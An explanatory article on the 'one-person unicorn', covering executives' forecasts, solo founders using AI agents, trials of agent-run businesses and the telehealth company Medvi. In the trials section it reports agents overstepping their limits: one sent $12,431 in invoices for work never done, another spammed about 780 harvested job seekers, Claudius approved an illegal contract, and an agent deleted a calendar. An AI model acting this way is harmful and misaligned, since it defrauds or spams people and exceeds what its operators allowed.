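# The one-person unicorn: AI agents and the solo billion-dollar company

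## What is the one-person unicorn, and where did the idea come from?

A one-person unicorn is a company worth at least one billion dollars whose founder is its only worker, with artificial intelligence doing what employees would otherwise do. Some people use the phrase more loosely and allow contractors or a few staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the idea famous in early 2024, when journalists reported his account of a bet among technology executives on the year the first such company would appear. People now often use the idea to ask how much of a company's work still needs people.

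"Unicorn" is investors' slang for a private company, one whose shares do not trade on a stock market, valued at $1 billion or more. A startup's valuation, the price of the whole company, usually comes from a funding round. If investors pay $50 million for a twentieth of the shares, the company is valued at $1 billion, whatever it earns. Startups often quote a revenue run rate, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so a firm that sold $10 million of goods in March may call itself a $120 million business even if it has never sold that much in a year. The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by annual revenue. A company needs $100 million of annual revenue to be a unicorn at a multiple of ten, and $500 million at a multiple of two.

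An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A chatbot can draft a reply to an angry customer, while an agent can also look up the order, issue the refund and send the reply. The one-person unicorn depends on agents because a founder would not have time to approve and carry out every step by hand.

### Altman's remark and its date

Altman told Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, that "my little group chat with my tech CEO friends" had a betting pool on the first year with a one-person billion-dollar company, as Confino (2024) reported in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, a Fortune article. He said such a company would have been unimaginable without AI "and now will happen." He didn't name a year himself in the passage reporters quoted.

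*The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024), Evan Armstrong's essay for the technology newsletter Every, gives a fuller version of the quotation. The quotation opens with a nearer and milder prediction, that there would be ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations "pretty soon". Confino left out that sentence, which deserves more attention than it gets because a ten-person unicorn would have been only a small step beyond what already existed.

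Accounts differ on when the conversation took place. Confino, writing on 4 February 2024, placed it at "a September conference", which most naturally means September 2023. Later accounts often say February 2024, possibly because of an editing change. Armstrong's essay of 8 February 2024 referred to "a recent interview", which became "a February interview" when Every reprinted the essay that September (Armstrong, 2024). Confino is the one who names an occasion, so it is more likely that the remark was made in September 2023 and became news in February 2024.

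### Earlier versions of the idea

James Currier, a partner at the venture capital firm NFX, had published a similar idea before either date. Confino dates Currier's essay, *The 3-Person Unicorn Startup*, to July, which means July 2023. Currier predicted that three very talented people could take a software business past $100 million in revenue. They would set up an AI system for each part of the business (sales prospecting, customer service, accounting and so on), leave it running, and return now and then to improve it.

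Currier argued that the team could be so small by using an idea from biology called allometric scaling, which describes how an animal's traits, such as heart rate and lifespan, rise or fall with body size. He applied this to headcount. A company with fewer people holds fewer meetings, recruits and manages less, rents less space and raises less money. Much of a company's labor goes into coordinating its other labor, so each job that AI removes also removes some management work, and the team can shrink again. The reasoning is plausible, but Currier's early evidence was thin. He wrote that customer service organizations had shed 90% of their people after adopting AI software, but he didn't name any of these organizations.

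Currier put the minimum at three people: an aggressive, visionary founder, a "numbers person" and a "words person". He told Confino that this was partly because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions. He also thought that the tools of early 2024 were already good enough and that founders only had to learn to use them. Armstrong disagreed, writing that agents at that time were far too weak to replace employees. He read the executives' pool as a bet on how fast AI would improve.

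The usual precedents are older than generative AI. Instagram, the photo-sharing app, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, or about $77 million per employee. (Currier's essay gives 12, but Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger says 13, as Swastik (2025) reported in *Billion-dollar company with just 1 human employee coming in 2026*.) Currier adds the messaging service WhatsApp, which by his figures had 50 people when it sold for $21 billion. That is $420 million per person, over two-fifths of the billion dollars per worker that a one-person unicorn would require.

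Plenty of Fish, a dating website, is the precedent for working alone. In 2008 its founder, Markus Frind, was the only employee, and the site made $10 million in profit. By 2015, when he sold the business to Match Group for $575 million, he had about 75 employees, and it was still not a unicorn. Armstrong ruled out Instagram as a model partly because it had no revenue when Facebook bought it.

### What the bet leaves undefined

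Altman's phrase, "a one-person billion-dollar company", leaves much undefined, including what the billion dollars measures. Armstrong took Altman to mean valuation and objected that startup valuations "are made up anyway". He joked that Altman could raise money at a billion-dollar valuation by posting that he had an idea for an AI company. Armstrong's own test was $100 million in annual recurring revenue (subscriptions and other income that renews each year), which would justify a billion-dollar valuation at ten times revenue. Many people who repeat the phrase don't specify either measure, so a company can be said to qualify with large sales and no valuation, or the reverse.

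Contractors are a harder problem, because almost any company can get its payroll down to one person by outsourcing. Armstrong had friends running software firms with $1 million to $10 million of recurring revenue and no full-time employees, but he thought their reliance on cheap part-time developers broke the spirit of the exercise. Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design startup Muse, told Confino that he would put "an asterisk" next to a founder who built a unicorn with contractors doing design and coding, and would save the prize for a true one-man shop.

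Versions of the idea differ on how long the founder must stay alone. In Confino's paraphrase of the bet, the founder reaches the valuation without hiring anyone. Altman later put it more loosely. In an August 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), he said it was "probably possible now" to found a one-person company whose value would later pass a billion dollars. On a generous reading, that would include a founder who started alone, as many do, and hired hundreds of people before reaching that value.

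People who run public forecasting questions have had to write rules for what counts as a one-person unicorn, and their rules differ. *What will be the first one-person company*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, accepts a valuation from a funding round, a secondary market or a share price. Its rules let a company use contractors "in the typical sense" but not as a substitute for employees, and the question's creator judges which is the case. Few people have traded on it. A stricter Manifold question, *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?*, requires a company that has never had anyone but the founder on full-time payroll, has outsourced none of its core activities and trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A company that met the last condition would no longer be a unicorn, since unicorns are private. One user asked how the question would resolve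 if a company had fewer than one person. In April 2025, the question's price implied a 37% chance.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question with a nearer deadline, the start of 2030. In late 2025, 60 forecasters put the chance at 6% in *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025). That figure is a year old and predates the agents of 2026, but it shows that outside forecasters were then much more doubtful than the people running AI companies.

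### From a bet to a sales pitch

After Altman, the best-known of those people is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Krieger, by then the company's chief product officer, asked Amodei when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear. Amodei answered 2026. Krieger replied that this was not that crazy, given what he had done with 13 people. Fast Company Middle East and other outlets reported the forecast.

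The prediction is often repeated with a probability of 70 to 80 percent, but the evidence that Amodei gave that number is weaker than the evidence that he gave the year. The number appears in an editorial note to *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, traeai's translated write-up of the following year's conference, and in promotional material from a startup accelerator. Neither source quotes Amodei saying it.

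In October 2025, Altman described billion-dollar companies with no humans in them, in an interview that Mink (2025) introduced in *Exclusive interview*. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*, he said that he and his friends had first bet on the one-person company and were now betting on the first billion-dollar company run entirely by AI agents. He expected that to take years.

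In spring 2026 the two chief executives gave different answers about whether the original bet was over. In April Altman wrote in an email that Medvi, a telehealth seller of weight-loss drugs, appeared to have won it for him, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution titled its post on the company *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* (2026). On 6 May, by traeai's account, Amodei told Anthropic's developers that nobody had strictly done it yet. He said two-person startups had reached $1 billion and solo founders had reached valuations in the hundreds of millions, but he named no companies. Eastern Eye reported him as saying that the prediction was on track. Either he did not know about Medvi or he was applying stricter terms than Altman. He also widened the claim a little. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* quotes him as saying the opportunity belonged to "one person or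 a tiny set of people", and traeai reported that he thought a team with AI doing the work of hundreds or thousands was more likely.

Some startups have made a small headcount a goal in itself. Swan AI planned to reach $30 million in recurring revenue with only its three founders. That is an ambitious $10 million per person, but at ten times revenue the company would still be worth only $300 million.

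Others sell to people who want to build such a company. The Rundown AI, a training business, turned Amodei's answer into an email to prospective founders, *3 $1B businesses you can build by 2026* (2025). Kuo Zhang, the president of the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com, announced "the age of the One-Person Unicorn" in a Fortune commentary, *Alibaba.com President* (2026), and recommended Accio Work, an AI tool from Alibaba, as a solo founder's back office.

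The Founder Institute, an accelerator that runs courses for new founders, has defined the term most loosely. On one page, it defines a solo unicorn as a startup "on a path to a billion-dollar valuation", which a startup could satisfy through ambition alone. The same page advertises a bootcamp called "Vibecode a Unicorn with Grok Bot". On another page, the institute says there is already a real example, and points to a billion-dollar acquisition of a product that was mostly one person's work. On a third, where it prefers the word "solocorn", it says founders are still racing to be first and cites as evidence the rising share of new startups with a single founder. But a startup with a single founder may have any number of employees.

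Nearly everyone who promotes the idea has something to gain from it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that agents run on, so they earn money when founders pay for agents instead of employees. Accelerators and marketplaces need a steady supply of people who believe they can start a company alone. Fortune (2026) notes that technology companies have long championed the idea of AI-powered solo entrepreneurs. The forecast could still be right, and Altman and Amodei have knowledge that outside forecasters lack because they see new models before the public does. But these incentives are a good reason to check whose definition of a one-person unicorn a claimed success meets.

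By September 2026, Altman's own pitch had become more modest. In an interview with Axios (2026), he spoke of the revenge of the "idea guy", a would-be entrepreneur with a concept but no technical skill, whom he used to find ridiculous. He said such a person could use OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to "start and run a small business effectively". Axios, which has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, observed that he was selling AI amid a massive backlash and that most people are "doers, not dreamers". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* pointed out that four days earlier he had told the same reporter that the next models would be sobering for everybody. Altman's success story was about a man who used an earlier model to write software for a niche in one industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each customer pays that much, the business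 takes in $300,000 a year and, valued at ten times revenue, is worth $3 million.

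## How could one founder and AI agents do the work of a company?

Software companies need fewer departments than most businesses, Currier told Confino. Ford, for example, needs separate operations for procurement, manufacturing, dealerships and more. A software founder can build a product once, update it occasionally and put most of the remaining effort into finding users. Currier and another investor, Alex Gurevich of Javelin Venture Partners, therefore expected the first one-person unicorn to sell consumer software. Gurevich also thought it could be an online shop selling directly to consumers. He was less hopeful about software for large companies, which expect regular customer service and tighter security.

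Even a consumer software company has to write code, find and help customers, keep accounts and sign contracts. ChatPRD, which sells AI software to product managers (the people who decide what a software team should build), shows roughly how much of this work one founder can hand to agents in 2026.

### How ChatPRD divides the work

Claire Vo runs ChatPRD without outside investors. It has more than 100,000 users, and she is its only full-time human employee, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). She has nine agents, each with its own job and tools, because she thinks specialists work better than one agent that does everything. They run on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents on one's own machines. She keeps them off her main computer by using Mac Minis and old laptops, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *From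 skeptic to true believer*. This precaution is sensible because OpenClaw deleted her family calendar the first time she tried it. Some of the agents handle family errands rather than company business.

The saving is easiest to measure in sales. Vo said on Lenny's Podcast that an agent called Sam answers every sales inquiry, work she used to pay someone to do for ten hours a week. Claw Times reports that one of her agents drafts sales emails that reach prospective customers within minutes of first contact. But these people have already shown interest in ChatPRD, so the agent doesn't have to find them.

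In marketing, an agent called Howie analyzes the audience of Vo's podcast and suggests titles, topics and guests. She also has an agent for marketing and support, according to Kieran's newsletter for solo founders, *I've built this constellation of nine agents*. Chili Piper, a larger American software company, has gone further. It cut its marketing team from 22 people to two and uses more than 1,000 agents, according to Grosereanu (2026) in *DOCUMENT. Peste 1.000 de agenți AI construiți de angajați*. But its employees built those agents, and a solo founder would have to build them alone.

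Vo's agents also write code, but more code does not by itself make a better product. Someone still has to decide which features are worth having, test them and judge whether they are ready. In a one-person company, the founder does all of that or trusts agents to do it.

In finance and legal work, an agent's permissions matter more than its skill. An agent can send an invoice or read a contract, but the founder is responsible if the invoice is false or the contract is bad. Founders therefore have good reason to let agents prepare payments and documents but keep final approval for themselves.

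Supervising agents is itself a job. Vo called her system "a pain to set up" and "not hands off". *Digital Co-Founders* (Rezazadeh and Bonehgazy, 2025), a conceptual paper on solo businesses, lists the new tasks: writing instructions, overseeing the agents, making ethical judgments and coordinating the whole system. It adds that a constant supply of AI-generated options may worsen decision fatigue.

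Vo also brought experience and an audience to the company, neither of which another founder could get by copying her nine agents. She had worked in technology for 20 years, including three stints as a chief product or technology officer, and had 50,000 followers on X. Many of the people who already knew her work were the product managers she wanted as customers.

### The arithmetic of a billion-dollar subscription business

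ChatPRD was bringing in six figures as a side project in June 2024, according to Every's *She Built an AI Product Manager Bringing in Six Figures* (2024). It has grown since, but its user numbers suggest a value well below a billion dollars. Even if all 100,000 users paid $20 a month, which is unlikely, it would take in $24 million a year and be worth $240 million at ten times revenue.

At the same price and multiple, a billion-dollar company needs $100 million in annual revenue, or about 417,000 paying customers. If each customer asks for help once a year, the company receives about 1,140 requests a day. If agents resolve 99% of them, the founder gets about 11 a day, which is roughly two hours' work at ten minutes each. If agents resolve 95%, the founder gets about 57 a day, or nine and a half hours' work, which leaves little time for anything else.

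One request a year is an optimistic assumption. With four a year, the founder would have to handle 46 requests a day even if agents resolved 99%. Those left to the founder would tend to be the hardest, such as disputed charges and lost data, so ten minutes each may be too little.

An agent can also close a request with a wrong answer. If it did this with 1% of the requests it closed, about 11 customers a day would get bad information, and the founder would not know until they complained. The telehealth company Medvi also had trouble with chatbot errors.

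Customers also leave. If 3% cancelled each month, the company would need about 12,500 new customers a month to stay the same size. Recent trials suggest that agents are much worse at winning new customers than at answering customers.

### What happened when agents ran businesses

The best-known trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In early 2025 they put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves.

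Claudius lost money. It found suppliers quickly and refused orders for dangerous items, but it priced tungsten cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, though it expected better tools and models to fix many of the faults.

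Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes fixes for many of these problems, including newer models, customer-tracking software and inventory records that showed what each item had cost. By the end, the business had expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

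Adding an AI manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic thought the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. That is a problem for a solo founder who wants some agents to check the work of others. An agent for custom clothing and gifts did better, apparently because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. This fits Vo's preference for specialists.

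People still did essential work in the second phase. Claudius could not buy anything without checking with a human. An employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents approved it. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a whole startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents and wrote about it in Wired in 2025.

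By June 2026, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, didn't think "humans can do much better" at running the vending business, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The same article says another Andon agent struggled when about 25 Fortune journalists sent it requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before it was due. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A founder could avoid some of these problems by running a separate copy of an agent for each customer, but the copies would still need accurate shared records.

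Andon's larger shops have struggled. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a store in San Francisco. Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

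Agents do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. As of September 2026, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with about $15,500 on average. But the simulation provides customers, whose purchases depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. A model that stocks the machine sensibly will therefore make sales, while a new company might not.

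Two trials in late 2026 required agents to find their own customers online, which is much closer to what a one-person software company has to do. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One model sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle more than half the time. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but a founder who left an agent unsupervised might not have known about them until a recipient threatened legal action.

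Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, used newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and each business had $1,000 and a bank account. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

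| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away willing customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable's result is more informative for a founder. It sold useful things, such as funeral programs and energy reports for building permits, but it spent about $1,710 to take in $698, or roughly $155 per sale against $63 of revenue. Only 1.7% of clicks on its ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, it would have come close to breaking even, before counting the cost of running the model.

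A subscription business charging $20 a month could afford to spend $155 to sign up each customer, since it would earn the money back in eight months. But signing up 417,000 customers at that price would cost about $65 million. A solo founder would have to raise that money, or have a product or audience that brings in customers for less.

Three days is a short trial, and many human founders sell nothing in their first week. These experiments also leave out the founder, who could have chosen a better product or stopped the false invoices. Still, they show that the founder of a one-person company would have a lot to do.

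### Objections to the idea

**Sales and trust.** Startup founder Dan Sutera told Confino that the head of a one-person unicorn would probably be a salesperson. He said AI could not close a sale with a major client and lacked the taste to pick the right design. A founder can avoid major clients by selling a cheap product through a website. Selling 1,000 contracts at $100,000 a year would also bring in $100 million, but if each client expected a one-hour call every three months, the calls alone would take 4,000 hours a year, about twice a full-time job. Sutera's objection is therefore strong for business software and weaker for consumer software, though a consumer company still has to persuade hundreds of thousands of strangers to trust it.

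**High-stakes documents.** Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who studies trust in AI, told Confino that most founders would not let AI handle work where a mistake could be disastrous. His example was a long legal document, such as a contract with a major client or an investor's terms. He is probably right, but this is not a serious obstacle because a company signs few such documents. The founder can read them with an AI model's help and pay a law firm to check them, as companies with hundreds of employees do. A harder problem is that a founder who reviews only the important documents depends on agents to recognize them. Nobody had marked the onion contract as a legal matter, and the agents treated it as an ordinary sale.

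**Working alone.** Currier preferred three founders partly because he expected a lone one to make bad decisions. Agents can offer a second opinion, but Project Vend's chief executive shows how little that may help when the adviser has the same weaknesses as the agent it advises. Rezazadeh and Bonehgazy similarly note that solo founders lack partners who think differently. But even a founder with no employees can hear from investors, customers and other founders that an idea is bad, and Markus Frind made Plenty of Fish very profitable while working alone. Isolation makes a one-person unicorn less likely but not impossible, and it gives a successful founder a reason to hire someone long before the company is worth a billion dollars.

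If one person can build a product with AI agents, so can thousands of others. A solo founder interviewed on the podcast Profitable Founder said, "When everybody can do everything, nobody makes money." In *How AI Velocity is Rewriting the Rules for Engineering Leaders* (Bronsdon, 2025), Vo warns larger companies that their next competitor may be a solo builder who releases software faster than their whole team. Such a builder could also compete with her own product, ChatPRD.

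In an essay in Every, Evan Armstrong argues that when AI tools are open to everyone, the real advantages are trust and distribution, meaning the ability to reach customers. Vo's career supports this, as do the trials in which agents built businesses quickly but failed to find buyers. A founder with a large audience or a trusted name could keep customers even if a rival offered a similar product.

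This is the most serious of the four objections because better agents don't remove it, since they help the founder's rivals just as much. Competition could also quickly raise the number of customers the company needs to be worth $1 billion. If the founder had to halve the price to $10 a month, the company would need about 833,000 customers. If investors then paid only five times revenue because the product was so easy to copy, it would need nearly 1.7 million.

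## Has anyone built a one-person billion-dollar company?

No company is known to have met the strict definition. Medvi, the telehealth company that Sam Altman credited with winning his bet, had $401 million of sales in 2025, but it had two employees and no valuation, and other companies did much of its work. Polsia sells AI software to entrepreneurs, and its founder says he is the only employee. Investors valued it at $250 million in May 2026, a quarter of what the bet requires.

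### How Medvi worked

Matthew Gallagher launched Medvi from his house in Los Angeles in September 2024, after preparing for two months and spending $20,000 on software and the first month's marketing. Medvi sells GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy and Zepbound, to people who want them without visiting a doctor's office. Erin Griffith profiled the company in the New York Times on 2 April 2026, and The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* preserves her original wording.

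Medvi gained 300 customers in its first month and 1,000 more in its second. By the end of 2025 it had 250,000, and its net profit for the year was $65 million, or 16.2% of sales. The New York Times verified the revenue and profit from Medvi's financial records. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that some LinkedIn users still doubted the figures, one of them because the website's traffic looked too low. The Times's check is better evidence than a traffic estimate, though it is not the same as an audit.

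The $1.8 billion in the headline is the sales Gallagher expected in 2026. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* dismisses it as a run rate, but Medvi's actual run rate may have been lower. Gallagher said the company was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. Reaching $1.8 billion would require an average of $4.9 million a day, so he seems to have been counting on further growth. Much of that was to come from men's health products, which Medvi launched in February 2026. They attracted 50,000 customers in a month, and he expected them to overtake the weight-loss business within four months.

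Gallagher used more than a dozen AI tools to write the company's software and website text, generate pictures and videos for its ads, and answer its customers. He also built agents to pass information between his software systems. He cloned his voice so that software could make his personal appointments by phone, which gave him more time to work.

He left the medical side to two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, which handled Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. CareValidate, an Atlanta startup, provides software and a network of online doctors to businesses that want to sell prescription drugs. Its system connects each patient with a doctor and a pharmacy. OpenLoop, in Des Moines, offers a similar service. The two companies have about 700 employees between them, according to Investing 101's newsletter essay *The $1B Rorschach Test*. Not all of them worked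 on Medvi's orders, since OpenLoop has more than 100 client organizations by its chief executive's count.

The customer service chatbot caused Gallagher the most trouble. In testing, it gave out lasagna recipes. After the launch, it made up drug prices, which he honored, and told customers that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. It transferred anyone who wanted to talk to a person to Gallagher's cellphone, and he got more than 1,000 calls. He solved the problem by connecting Medvi to OpenLoop's and CareValidate's call-handling systems.

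As Medvi grew, Gallagher also replaced some of his software with people. He moved from AI accounting tools to an accounting firm and from the online service LegalZoom to a law firm. He hired two contract engineers, as well as agencies to help buy ads. Medvi's costs in 2025 were about $336 million, and The Star lists platform fees first, then marketing, then software. Much of the labor behind a Medvi order therefore still came from people employed by other companies.

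### Does Medvi win the bet?

Altman emailed the Times that he seemed to have won his bet and "would like to meet the guy" responsible. But Griffith wrote that Medvi was "technically" not a one-person billion-dollar company, because Gallagher had hired his brother and used contractors. She also noted that it had no outside funding and no official valuation.

The brother, Elliot, filters Gallagher's messages and calls so that Gallagher can focus on his priorities. Gallagher hired him in April 2025, according to *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*, an article by Maggie Harrison Dupré for the technology news site Futurism. Medvi therefore had one person on its payroll for only about its first seven months, when it was much smaller, although the profile's opening gives the impression that Elliot joined after the $401 million year.

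The missing valuation is a less serious objection, because a price can be estimated. A price of $1 billion would be about 2.5 times Medvi's 2025 sales or 15 times its 2025 profit. Neither multiple is extreme for a profitable company growing this fast, and a buyer who expected the profit to last might have paid that much.

There were good reasons to doubt that Medvi's success would last. Investing 101 calls revenue a poor guide to the company's value, since Medvi pays other firms to run its whole medical operation, spends heavily on ads in a crowded market and loses customers to whichever rival has the latest discount. The legal grounds for selling its drugs were also narrowing. Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from compounding copies of approved drugs, with exceptions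 that include shortages. The FDA declared an end to the shortage of tirzepatide, the active ingredient in Zepbound, in December 2024 and to the shortage of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, in February 2025.

Many sellers responded by adding ingredients such as vitamin B12 and arguing that the result was no longer a copy. On 1 April 2026, the day before the profile appeared, the FDA warned that such a mixture might still count as a copy unless the prescriber documented that the change made a significant difference for the particular patient, Buntz reported. A buyer who took that warning seriously would have offered much less than $1 billion.

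It is also unclear how much of Medvi's success was due to AI. Investing 101 attributes it instead to platforms that let a newcomer sell prescription drugs, rules that regulators had relaxed during the pandemic, and enormous demand for GLP-1s. On this view, Gallagher could have built the same company seven years earlier if those conditions had existed.

That probably understates AI's role. Gallagher's previous startup, Watch Gang, sold wristwatches by subscription, hired 60 people and never made a profit. Watches are harder to sell than weight-loss drugs, so the comparison is weak evidence. But AI clearly let him produce a website, software and many ads without hiring a team, though some of those ads were deceptive.

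### What the profile left out

The FDA had sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile. It was one of 30 that the agency sent that day and made public on 3 March, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients. The FDA objected to images on medvi.io that showed Medvi's name on drug vials, because they suggested that Medvi made the drugs. It also objected to claims that the products had the same active ingredients as Wegovy and other brands, which it said falsely implied FDA approval. The letter gives the agency's own conclusions, which no court has tested. The FDA threatened to seize the products or seek an injunction if Medvi did not fix the problems.

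Gallagher replied in a statement on 8 April that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer that earns a fee for sending customers to Medvi, and that Medvi's real address was medvi.org. He said the affiliate's text was out of date and that Medvi had made the affiliate remove it. He also said his company had "never received a letter from the FDA."

That last claim is hard to believe. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at a suite in Newark, Delaware. Court papers from the previous November give the same suite as the address of MEDVi, LLC's registered agent.

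Even if an affiliate did run medvi.io, Medvi's own site had the same problem. Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that medvi.org's homepage displayed the same kind of Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025. When she first investigated medvi.io, in May 2025, the site listed a medvi.org email address for inquiries and had no notice that an affiliate ran it. Medvi did not answer when she asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site.

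The profile also didn't mention that many ads for Medvi ran under the names of doctors who appeared not to exist. On 3 April, Buntz's publication, Drug Discovery & Development, searched Meta's public ad library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active ads. The names on them included a "Professor Albust Dongledore". A "Dr. Robert Whitworth" promoted Medvi's erectile dysfunction drug from a Facebook page categorised as "Entertainment website", which listed a Montana address that also appears not to exist.

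Gallagher blamed affiliates for these too. He told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising and that Medvi worked to remove such ads when it found them. After Business Insider raised the matter with him, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

Affiliates may well have made many of the ads, but Medvi almost certainly knew that some showed AI-generated doctors. In a statement on 8 April, the company claimed that it had only recently learned of such ads. But its website already carried a notice that people in its ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors", and Gallagher had been defending the images on X for days by comparing them to stock photographs.

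Griffith did mention the altered patient photographs, but she called them "shortcuts" that Gallagher had since fixed. In May 2025, Futurism had traced several of them to their sources. "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds with Medvi, was a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol. Someone had changed his face, apparently with AI. A doctor whom Medvi listed as a partner told Futurism he had nothing to do with the company.

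The fix, if there was one, did not last. Dupré found that in March 2026 medvi.org again displayed before-and-after pictures of a "Michael P", a "Sandra K" and a "Melissa C", but the pictures now showed different people. Some of the new pictures also looked AI-generated, including one in which Sandra's fingers blended into her phone.

The Times later added an editor's note to the profile, which Dupré quotes in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*. The editors wrote that readers had pointed out legal and regulatory actions against Medvi and that "our piece should have included that information". They revised the article to mention the FDA letter and a class action over spam.

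Techdirt had wanted a full retraction because it said deceptive marketing had produced the growth the Times was celebrating. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI skeptic, called Medvi a warning sign of how people can abuse AI. The critics are right that Medvi is a poor argument for the one-person company. But Techdirt goes too far in saying that Medvi's success had "very little to do with" AI, since the same article argues that AI let Gallagher and his affiliates produce misleading ads faster and more cheaply than a human team could. Nobody has shown what share of Medvi's sales came from those ads.

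### The lawsuits

The plaintiff in the spam case, *James v. Medvi LLC*, sued Medvi itself in a federal court in California on 20 March 2026, alleging that it benefited from deceptive emails sent by affiliates. One email had the subject line "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic" and linked to a Medvi page. The plaintiff seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If the plaintiff won in full and each person had received one email, Medvi would owe $100 million, more than its profit for 2025.

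In an earlier federal suit, *Siuksta v. MEDVi, LLC*, the plaintiff accused Medvi of violating a telephone marketing law. Medvi did not appear in court, and the plaintiff voluntarily dropped the case, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

A third suit is about a drug that Medvi sold, but Medvi is not a defendant. Darby Day, a customer in North Carolina, sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy business Triad Rx in November 2025. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Day alleges that they sold tirzepatide pills that could not work. According to the complaint, Zepbound is an injection, and digestive enzymes destroy tirzepatide before it can reach the bloodstream. Day bought the pills through Medvi, which Day describes as one of dozens of nearly identical websites with OpenLoop at the center. The case does not concern injectable tirzepatide.

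These are allegations, but outside sources support the central one. Techdirt reports that Eli Lilly, which makes Zepbound, says nobody has studied tirzepatide pills in humans. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, told Futurism that there was no published evidence for them. In April 2026, medvi.org still had a page showing a Medvi-branded bottle of the tablets.

OpenLoop also had a data breach in January 2026 that affected its clients' customers. The hacker claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients, and OpenLoop has confirmed that the breach affected at least 68,160 people in Texas. A founder who outsources medical work still depends on the outside firm to do it safely.

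The James and Day cases were both open in April 2026, and there appear to be no reports of a ruling in either since. Medvi is private and does not have to publish its accounts, so it is unclear whether its sales are close to $1.8 billion. Gallagher's projection seems to be the latest public sales figure.

The FDA sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies on 16 June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026).

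### Polsia, Base44 and Midjourney

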